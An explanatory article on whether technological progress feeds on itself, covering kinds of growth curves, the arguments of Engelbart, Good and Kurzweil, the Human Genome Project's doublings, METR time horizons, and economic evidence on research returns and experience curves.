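# Feedback in technological progress: why change can look gradual for a long time and then come quickly

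## What is the argument that technological progress feeds on itself?

People make tools with other tools. Engineers cut the parts of new machine tools on older ones, and programmers use existing software to write new software. According to the feedback argument, if better tools also make people better at improving tools, technological progress should accelerate. Writers on computing have made versions of this argument since the 1960s. It matters more now that companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing part of the work of building AI, because it then bears on how soon AI might change the world on a large scale.

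### The steps

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. For technology the reasoning goes like this:

1. People use tools to make tools.
2. A better tool lets them make the next improvement sooner, or make a bigger one.
3. So the rate of improvement rises as the tools improve.

Computers are the usual example. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described how engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they worked at computer workstations that filled in many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the computers with little direct human intervention. A faster chip makes a faster workstation, which lets an engineer test more candidate designs in a week. The next chip then arrives sooner, or is better than it would have been, and goes into the next workstation.

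The argument can fail at step 2. A better kettle doesn't help anyone design kettles. Better chips do help chip designers, but designers tend to find the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones may get harder faster than the tools get better. Only measurement can show which effect is larger. Even where step 2 holds, step 3 is weaker than it sounds, because several quite different kinds of growth have a rising rate of improvement.

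### Kinds of growth

Each row below starts at 1 and follows its own rule.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 at each step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Exponential | double at each step | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Superexponential | multiply by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on | 1 | 6 | 120 | 5,040 | 362,880 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 divided by the number of steps left before step 8 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite |
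| S-curve | almost double at first, with a ceiling of 50 | 1 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 28.3 | 42.0 |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth has a constant proportional rate, so every doubling takes the same time (the doubling time, here one step) and the curve has no turning point. In superexponential growth, the proportional rate rises, and doublings generally take less and less time. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

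Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, if the formula held until then. In the table, the hyperbolic quantity takes four steps to double the first time, then two, then one, then half a step, and it would double infinitely many times before step 8. Yet at step 6 it is still smaller than the quantity that grows by simple addition. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone who works with such models of AI believes growth will become infinite. Users of these models expect the formula to fit for a while and then break down.

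One equation covers several of these cases. Let A be the level of a technology and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. Economists often write

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant and p, the feedback exponent, measures how strongly the present level affects the speed of further progress (Ord writes r for it). At p = 0 the level makes no difference and growth is linear. At p = 1 growth is exponential, and at any p above 1 it is hyperbolic. Between 0 and 1 the feedback is real but weak: at p = ½, for instance, A grows roughly as the square of time, faster than a straight line but with each doubling slower than the last. Steps 1 to 3 establish only that p is above 0. They do not get as far as an exponential, let alone anything faster.

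The remaining rows come from other equations. Subtracting a term that starts tiny and becomes large, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, gives an S-curve with its ceiling at K. Ord shows that dA/dt = A log A gives superexponential growth without a singularity, so a rising growth rate in data does not by itself mean that a curve will reach infinity in finite time.

The shape of a growth curve depends on the chart's vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the stretch from 0 to 10 is as tall as the stretch from 10 to 20. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the stretch from 1 to 10 is as tall as the stretch from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while superexponential growth bends upwards and an S-curve runs straight for a while before it flattens.

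Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) uses the Internet to show how an ordinary chart can hide early exponential growth. The Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. On an ordinary chart 80 centimetres tall, the earlier rise is about half a millimetre high and the later one 60 centimetres. On a logarithmic chart they are the same height, because both are fourfold increases. Most people didn't notice the growth until the mid-1990s, although anyone who plotted the figures on a logarithmic chart could have seen it coming.

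### Engelbart, Good and Kurzweil

Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave an early version of the argument in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963). He wanted to make people better at dealing with complex problems, and he treated a person and their equipment, language, methods and training as a single system to redesign. As an example, he imagined a typewriter with a pencil-like reader that copies any line of print the writer sweeps it along. This makes drafts easy to rearrange, which makes it practical to keep more elaborate files, and better files allow still more complicated ways of working. Engelbart thought people had always improved their mental tools through such chains, slowly, as new products reached the market, and that deliberate research could make the process much faster. He planned to start with programmers,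 since they could use whatever they built to build the next thing.

The Doug Engelbart Institute now applies the idea to organisations, urging them to improve how they improve as well as how they work. It compares an organisation that keeps making step-by-step improvements with one that gets faster at improving. This is a modest claim, since Engelbart's 1963 framework was a plan for research in which people would do the designing throughout, and he warned readers against treating it as a detailed prediction.

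In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines" without people. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord points out, the reasoning relies on repetition, with each AI building a successor that is better at AI research than it is.

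This version has a threshold that Engelbart's does not. Human designers set the pace until machines can do the whole job of design, but they need not afterwards. "Unquestionably" is too strong a word for the predicted explosion, because the passage leaves out how much better each machine would be and how long each would take to build. If every gain were half the size of the one before, an endless series of machines would add up to only twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2).

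Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who later popularised the word "singularity" for this prospect, quotes more of Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). In that passage, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

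Kurzweil's version, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is the most sweeping. Kirkus Reviews summarised the book's central idea as the claim that the time between meaningful events shrinks as a system becomes more ordered. The reviewer added that the book's forecast of machines with human memory and intelligence in about twenty years required some faith in breakthroughs that nobody could yet foresee.

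In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil stated the "law of accelerating returns" as a general rule for evolutionary processes, including both biological evolution and technology. Methods that emerge at one stage help to create the next, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate increases too. Any particular method follows an S-curve, but as it nears its limit another takes over and overall growth continues. Kurzweil counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method in computing. The main evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Computing speed for a given sum of money doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

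The essay is best known for predicting that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This prediction requires only plain exponential growth, since Kurzweil assumed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times, and so on, ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress. If the first decade runs at the 2001 rate instead, the total is half that.

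In his essay, Kurzweil modeled this feedback using V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that dW/dt is proportional to W, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. In this model, then, using tools to make better tools does not shorten the doubling time. To shorten it, Kurzweil added N, the spending on computation. He described this spending as a second feedback loop, but in the equations he simply assumed that it grows exponentially too.

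With spending included, knowledge grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. The solution printed in 2001 mistakenly has the square of time in its exponent, which makes the growth rate rise only linearly. Kurzweil's later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has the double exponential. A double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, as a mathematical singularity would. Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean a coming period of change so fast that it breaks with earlier history, and he granted that the growth rates would stay finite. Ord reports that Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely and found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

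Kurzweil and Good both base their forecasts on feedback, but the forecasts differ. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that their basic claims support each other while the strong forms conflict. Extending Moore's law smoothly to 2099 assumes that the curve won't change when machines become cleverer than people, whereas on Good's view progress should speed up at that point.

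### Feedback, late change and nearness

Discussions of this subject often treat three separate claims as one: that technology feeds on itself, that most of the change in a long process comes late, and that transformative AI is therefore near. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Feedback does not always put most of the change near the end. If technology starts small and grows at a rate proportional to the square root of its level (p = ½), the last tenth of the time brings about 19 per cent of the growth. If it instead grows exponentially and doubles ten times, the last tenth brings about half. On a completed S-curve, change is fastest in the middle.

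The fact that most of the change comes late also doesn't mean it will come soon. Suppose transformative AI needed a thousandfold improvement in some technology, which is about ten doublings. At one year per doubling that takes a decade, and at twenty years per doubling it takes two centuries. In both cases, about half of the improvement comes in the last doubling. To predict a date, a forecaster has to choose a quantity that determines what AI can do, and know its present level, its doubling time and the level required.

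Kurzweil did try to supply all of these. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The trend implied that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. But he also concedes that such hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he makes a separate argument, mostly about scanning and copying the brain, to explain where the software would come from. The feedback law gave the rate at which computing power would grow. The level that computers had to reach came from an estimate about neurons, and the step from computing power to intelligence came from a view about neuroscience. Either of these could be wrong even if the law is right.

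Transformative AI could also be near without any such feedback. Developers might build it by spending more on existing methods, with no help from AI in the research.

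## Why does most of an exponential's change fall near its end?

When a quantity doubles, it adds as much as it had built up in all the time before. If every doubling takes equally long, the last one takes up only a small part of a long history but adds half of the final level.

### The last doublings

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles n times, so that it ends at 2^n. With k doublings still to go it stood at 2^(n−k), which is a share 2^(−k) of the final level. The last k doublings supplied the rest:

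share of the final level = 1 − 2^(−k)

Each doubling adds as much as was there before it, so the last doubling supplies 50 per cent of the final level, the last two 75 per cent, the last three 87.5 per cent and the last seven 99.2 per cent.

So far this is true of anything that doubles. A child who grows from 90 to 180 centimetres also gains half of the final height in the last doubling, but it takes most of childhood. In exponential growth the last doubling takes no longer than the first, so the crowding depends on how many doublings there have been. Over n doublings, the final fraction f of the time brings this share of all the growth:

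(1 − 2^(−fn)) / (1 − 2^(−n))

| Doublings in all | Total increase | Share of the growth in the last tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 13% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 50% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 75% |
| 40 | about 1 trillion times | 94% |

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is growing exponentially, but it takes about 35 years to double, and the last tenth of that period brings little more than a tenth of the growth. Computing, by contrast, has been through dozens of doublings.

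The traditional illustration is a story, first recorded in 1256, in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first 32 squares hold 4,294,967,295 grains, or about 279 tonnes. All 64 hold 1.8 × 10^19 grains, which is about four billion times as many as the first 32 squares hold and more than 1,400 times the world's current yearly wheat harvest.

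Kurzweil coined the phrase "the second half of the chessboard" for the stage at which exponential growth begins to matter to a business. Every square, not just square 33, where the second half begins, holds one grain more than all the squares before it combined. When the ruler runs out of grain depends on the size of the granary. A store of 1,000 tonnes runs out on square 34, and a store a thousand times larger lasts only until square 44.

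### Kurzweil's genome example

Kurzweil applied the same arithmetic to the Human Genome Project, an international effort begun in 1990 to read the three billion letters (bases) of human DNA. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor, he wrote that researchers had collected only 1 per cent of the genome by the mid-1990s, halfway through the project. But the amount of genetic data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings take 1 per cent past 100 per cent (2^7 = 128). On that view, the fifteen-year project was on schedule with 1 per cent done, and it finished two years early.

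These figures can be checked against reports from the time. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998), by the Sanger Centre in Britain and Washington University's sequencing centre, says the world's laboratories had finished 190 million bases by September 1998. NHGRI, the American funding body, gave a total of 260 million in March 1999 in *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The figure for May 2000 comes from the Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000), and the one for late 2001 comes from Francis Collins, the project's spokesperson, quoted in Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*. "Finished" means no more than one error in 10,000 bases.

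| Date | Finished share of the genome | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 6% | |
| March 1999 | 9% | 13 months |
| May 2000 | 20% | 12 months |
| Late 2001 | 55% | 12 months |
| April 2003 | about 99% | 20 months |

The last row uses the figure that NHGRI (2003) gave for the regions of the genome that contain genes.

Yearly doubling describes the project well until the last stretch, when growth slowed as the project neared completion. "Halfway" is less accurate, because if the same rate held before 1998, the project passed 1 per cent around the beginning of 1996, about five years into the planned fifteen. Seven yearly doublings from then would end in early 2003, very close to when the project actually finished.

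It's less clear that the example shows a law of technology. Until 1995 the project concentrated on maps of the genome and on the smaller genomes of yeast and a worm, so the low early share partly reflects the order of the work. Funding also affected the pace. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports a talk by Bob Waterston, who ran the Washington University centre, on how the laboratories had to scale up greatly after a disappointing total in 1998. In March 1999, NHGRI announced $81.6 million in new grants for three American groups, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next twelve months. Better machines and chemistry helped, but someone who extrapolated the curve in 1996 would have been right partly because funders later decided to pay for the expansion.

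The shape of the curve also depends on what one counts. If rough drafts count as well as finished sequence, coverage rose from about 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent in roughly fifteen months, with a doubling time of under five months. In May 2000 the consortium had assembled 85 per cent of the genome in draft but finished only 20 per cent. The endpoint also depended partly on how one defined it. An unofficial tally, Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, puts the finished length at 2.86 billion bases, 92 per cent of the size scientists had estimated in 1995. The genome was a little smaller than expected, and the project had excluded some complex regions.

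### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil could treat 1 per cent as nearly finished because biologists already knew roughly how long the genome was. The growth curve alone couldn't have shown that the process was near its end, because at every point on an exponential the last few doublings account for most of the growth so far.

The apparent bend in an exponential curve, often called its "knee", depends on where the chart ends. On an ordinary chart, the line runs almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply near the right-hand edge. If the chart is just tall enough for the final value, and the bend is defined as the point where the line reaches a tenth of that height, the bend always falls 3.3 doublings before the end. For something that doubles every year, a chart that stops in 2000 has its bend in late 1996. If the chart runs on to 2010, the bend moves to late 2006, and the line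 looks flat all the way to 2000.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis makes the same objection to Kurzweil's talk of a knee. The bend moves when someone changes the vertical scale, and it disappears on a logarithmic axis. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar point about dates in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium. Anyone who charts exponential progress up to their own day will find the steep part just arriving, and Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800.

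Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its later doublings can have much larger effects. He pointed out that the Internet's early doublings interested only a few thousand scientists, but the same doublings changed the world ten years later. Kurzweil also rightly objected to one of Kelly's charts, which extended a straight line across a logarithmic time axis. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal multiples of the time before the present, so the present is infinitely far along it.

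Kurzweil's reply about the Internet is fair, but it relies on more than exponential growth. The later doublings mattered because the network could then connect enough people and businesses, and the growth curve doesn't show how many that takes.

Modis tries to get round this by treating the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact, and then asking how much growth is left if the curve is really the start of an S-curve. An S-curve resembles an exponential early on, but when it has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a proportion s/(1 − s). At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the gap is 15 per cent. Modis takes that as the point where nobody could still confuse the two, which leaves about a sevenfold rise. For American oil production, he puts the knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses used for personal transport. Cumulative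 production was then about 7 per cent of its fitted ceiling, which leaves a fourteenfold rise.

The formula is sound, but the conclusion that little growth can remain after the knee also depends on assuming that nothing has a serious impact on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size. This assumption doesn't follow from the logistic equation. Modis supports it with a few cases and an analogy with seedlings, which rabbits can eat. For Moore's law, Modis also set the ceiling in advance by requiring the fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s.

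### Which end did Amodei mean?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his biggest surprise of the previous three years was how few people recognised that the end of the exponential was near (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Amodei said AI models had progressed from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. The end he had in mind was the next level of ability, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". According to Patel's summary of Anthropic's forecast, such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and could operate the same software as people who do digital work. Amodei put the chance of reaching this within ten years at 90 per cent. He also had a hunch,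 "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years.

The remark therefore depends on a comparison with human experts, which the growth curve doesn't provide. Someone could accept the same rate of progress but put the end later because they think useful "geniuses" need an ability the models lack, such as learning on the job over months. Patel pressed that objection for much of the conversation. Amodei answered that existing methods might be enough, and that even if they weren't, developers might well solve the problem within a year or two.

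Amodei also discussed a second exponential, Anthropic's revenue, which has a different kind of end. It had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said this obviously couldn't continue forever, because the economy is only so large, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. Four more tenfold years from $10 billion would bring revenue to $100 trillion, close to the yearly output of the whole world. So growth has to slow before about 2030, though the earlier revenue figures alone couldn't show this.

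Fast exponentials also make timing errors expensive. Companies have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and if growth is tenfold a year, a forecast that is one year early is ten times too high. Amodei gave this as the reason Anthropic didn't buy computing power on the assumption that the trend would hold, since a one-year error could bankrupt the company.

### Growth that has its own end date

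Hyperbolic growth does have a special date. Its formula is

A = C / (T − t)

where t is the present time, T is the date of the singularity and C is a constant. Whenever the remaining time halves, the level doubles.

Ord describes an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4), so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in four years. Nobody expects this to happen in practice, since building a new generation of chips takes some minimum time.

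The following comparison stops both kinds of growth at a thousandfold increase and gives each the same total time.

| Increase so far | Time used, exponential | Time used, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 33% | 90% |
| 100 times | 67% | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 100% | 100% |

A hyperbola's late rush is a feature of the process itself. Its steep part stays next to T, whereas the steep part of an exponential moves with the edge of the chart when someone extends it. We can find T from the reciprocal, 1/A, which equals (T − t)/C and so falls in a straight line to zero at T. With perfect data, people who fitted a hyperbola in different decades would all get the same year, whereas Kelly's chart-makers each find the bend in their own era. Real data are noisy, and the formula may fail well before T.

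In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten makes the same distinction between the two cases. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity and thought virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had done so over the long run, its growth rate rising from about 0.001 per cent a year to about 1 per cent. Their disagreement is about the historical record, so arithmetic can't settle it.

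### The choice of measure

Grains of wheat and bases of DNA can be counted, and doubling the count doubles the amount. Ability is harder to measure, and the same progress can form differently shaped curves on different scales.

In chess, for example, players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. Leaving draws aside, a player rated d points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10^(d/400) to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every additional 120 points or so doubles the odds. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate. Ord points out that their progress is therefore linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

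General measures of AI have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen in close to a straight line, though more steeply since 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes with a stated probability. Time horizons have risen exponentially. The two charts look very different, but they use similar statistical models, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of the task's length, so each equal step in ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. On METR's set of tasks, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to solving about 6 per cent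 more of the tasks.

Whether most of an exponential's change comes late depends on the scale used to measure it. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, and that its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, that gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, simply because the time horizon more than doubled. Few people would accept that as a description of what happened. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is one step among many, and exponential growth is spread evenly over time. The claim that most of the progress in AI will come late therefore needs a reason to care about absolute amounts on the chosen scale. There is such a reason for revenue, but capability has no agreed unit.

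Taking logarithms can also straighten the curve of faster growth. If a quantity grows as a double exponential, its logarithm grows as a plain exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. Whether a curve is superexponential can therefore depend on whether we plot the quantity or its logarithm. But taking a logarithm cannot remove a singularity because, as Ord explains, when a quantity rises past every limit before some date, its logarithm does too.

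When a scale has a fixed maximum, however, steady improvement can produce a hyperbola if it is measured another way. Suppose a machine's failures fall steadily from ten per thousand hours to eight, six, four, two and finally none. The average time between failures rises from 100 hours to 125, 167, 250 and 500, and then becomes infinite. These times follow an exact hyperbola, even though the failure rate fell in equal steps. Ord compares such cases to a singularity that once appeared at the event horizon in the mathematics of black holes, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

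Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. A system with an infinite time horizon would complete the kinds of computer tasks in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work, which those tests don't measure. Another system might also solve much harder problems with less computing power.

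## Do better tools really speed up the making of better tools?

A feedback loop speeds up growth only if better tools help by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a simple example. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests two of them, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. Later it has 400 units of input. If output has doubled to 40, the system reinvests four and still grows by 1 per cent. If output has quadrupled to 80, it reinvests eight and grows by 2 per cent. If output has risen only to 30, it reinvests three and growth drops to 0.75 per cent, even though the system still reinvests a tenth of its output.

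### Jones's research equation

Several economic models of the early 1990s had the growth rate of technology rising with the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial countries contradicts this, and proposed a weaker version. Economists now apply his equation to single technologies too:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is the level of the technology. The other terms work like this:

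- L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = ½ they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.
- β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the technology improves, after subtracting whatever help the better technology gives.

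With a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β. Growth is exponential at β = 0 and linear at β = 1. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink over time. So any β above zero rules out exponential growth unless research effort keeps rising. Ord notes that in Jones's account the extra researchers came from a growing population, which technology had made possible.

In Kurzweil's 2001 equations, knowledge grows in proportion to its own level, which amounts to setting β at zero. He therefore assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, which is the point in dispute.

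A single number, the returns to research, sums up how λ and β combine. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

For this rate to stay constant, the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). That happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

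If r is 2, each doubling of yearly research effort goes with two doublings of the technology. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles. The ratio of growth rates is a fair estimate of r only if both rates have been steady for a while.

### Chips and crops

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for fields where they could measure both research effort and its results. They divided each technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers, estimated as research spending divided by researchers' wages. If this ratio falls over time, each researcher is contributing a smaller percentage gain than before.

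Progress per researcher has fallen sharply in computer chips. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, although density still doubled about every two years. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, reports that yields of major American crops rose by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research devoted to them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, where many more researchers were producing progress at the old rate. Across the economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

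The chip and crop figures are steady enough to give a rough r.

| Technology | Rise in research effort | Doublings of effort | Doublings of the technology | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18 times | 4.2 | 21.5 | about 5 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009, least extra research | 6 times | 2.6 | 0.9 | about 0.3 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009, most extra research | 24 times | 4.6 | 0.9 | about 0.2 |

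Forethought also estimates that r is about 5 for chip technology. So ideas can get harder to find in a field where research still produces large gains. Whether r is above 1 becomes important if AI replaces the researchers, which a later section discusses.

We can use the chip figures to ask what would have happened if the industry had kept its 1971 research effort. Suppose there is no duplicated effort (λ = 1), so that β = 1/r = 0.2. With L fixed and A starting at 1, Jones's equation has the solution

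A^β = 1 + β · g · t

where g is the starting growth rate, about 0.35 a year for a two-year doubling time. After 43 years A^0.2 is about 4, so density has risen about a thousandfold. The actual trend gives a rise of about three million times. In the imaginary case the doublings also get slower, from one every two years to one every eight.

The other assumption to vary is λ. If duplication is heavy (λ = ½, β = 0.1), extra researchers matter less, and the 1971 workforce would have achieved a rise of about 9,000 times, with doublings slowing to one every five years. Some evidence supports a low λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites one survey of published estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and another that found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. On either assumption, though, steady doubling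 depended on growing effort.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the feedback exponent p as an elasticity, here the percentage change in the speed of progress caused by a one per cent change in the technology's level. It says the elasticity is well below 1 in traditional industries "ranging from agriculture to semiconductors". That fits farming well. With λ = 1, the crop figures imply an elasticity of about −2 to −4, so higher yields make even the next absolute gain slower. For chips, however, the elasticity is 0.8 or 0.9, only slightly too low for acceleration.

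### Problems with counting research

These estimates depend on an accurate count of research effort. Erdil and colleagues list several ways to miscount it, some of which make the estimate of r too high and others too low. If the count leaves out better laboratory equipment or more computing power that helped the researchers, effort grew faster than measured and the true r is lower. If a rush of spending drew in less able researchers, effort grew more slowly than measured and the true r is higher. The estimate also depends on whom the count includes. A count of the people who work on the leading chess programs starts near zero, so it grows much faster than a count of everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, that choice can change r a great deal.

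Bloom and colleagues had the same problem. They wanted to study the falling price of artificial light, which has an excellent long record, but the improvements came from work on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not build a research series that covered all of it. They studied cases where they could match inputs to outputs, and those cases may not be typical.

A more basic problem is that dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that the effort caused the progress. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to data with more careful statistical methods, they often found that no measure of research effort made the fit significantly better than leaving effort out (λ = 0). This doesn't show that research is useless, because two quantities that both rise smoothly for decades contain very little information about which one drives the other.

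*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion more directly. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research had increased. Patenting more still went with faster growth, about as strongly as before, but the growth firms achieved apart from their patents had fallen. According to an essay in Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that patents per research dollar had risen 50 per cent since 1977, though the data were too variable to be sure of any increase. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, had tripled per dollar. The essay concludes that researchers are as inventive as ever but markets have become worse at spreading what they invent, as when farmers don't buy the better seeds.

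This is a reasonable explanation for slow growth in the whole economy, but it works less well for chips. Transistor density is a property of the chip, so buyers' reluctance wouldn't make each doubling take 18 times the research. Bloom and colleagues also measure how many researchers it takes to improve a technology by a given percentage, whereas Fort and colleagues measure how many it takes to produce a patent. Both findings can be true if each patent now adds a smaller percentage than it used to. Changes in patent law can also affect the number of patents without any change in research.

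### Falling costs and growing production

Engineers noticed long ago that products get cheaper as factories make more of them. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from the case of aircraft, that cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

cost = B · (units made so far)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, the cost of making one unit of a product is proportional to the total made so far raised to the power −w. If w is 0.32, every doubling of that total cuts the cost by a fifth. The resulting curve is called an experience curve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions that the cost of the Ford Model T followed it quite well.

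An experience curve describes diminishing returns, although it can look like good evidence that progress builds on itself, since each unit made helps to make the next one cheaper. A factory that makes 1,000 units every year doubles its total in the second year, again by the end of the fourth, and again by the end of the eighth. If each doubling cuts the unit cost by a fifth, each cut takes twice as long as the last, so costs fall at a steady rate only if production keeps growing. The exponent w is a kind of r, with production in place of research.

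Lower costs can increase production, because people buy more of a product when it is cheaper. Suppose prices follow costs and sales rise by e per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price. Yearly production is then proportional to total production to date raised to the power w · e, so growth is exponential if w · e = 1 and faster if it is higher. With w = 0.32, exponential growth would require sales to rise by more than 3 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. Sales of some new products might rise that much for a time, until most people who want one have it.

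Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering between 10 and 39 years. They mainly compared it with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time regardless of what anyone does. For each year in the records, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and checked the forecasts against the later data. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two formulas usually erred in the same direction.

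The two laws fit almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of the 62 technologies. When production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, cost is a power of production, with w equal to the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which production grows. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out earlier. The laws differ in what they predict if a government pays for extra production, which would lower costs under Wright's law but have no effect on them under Moore's.

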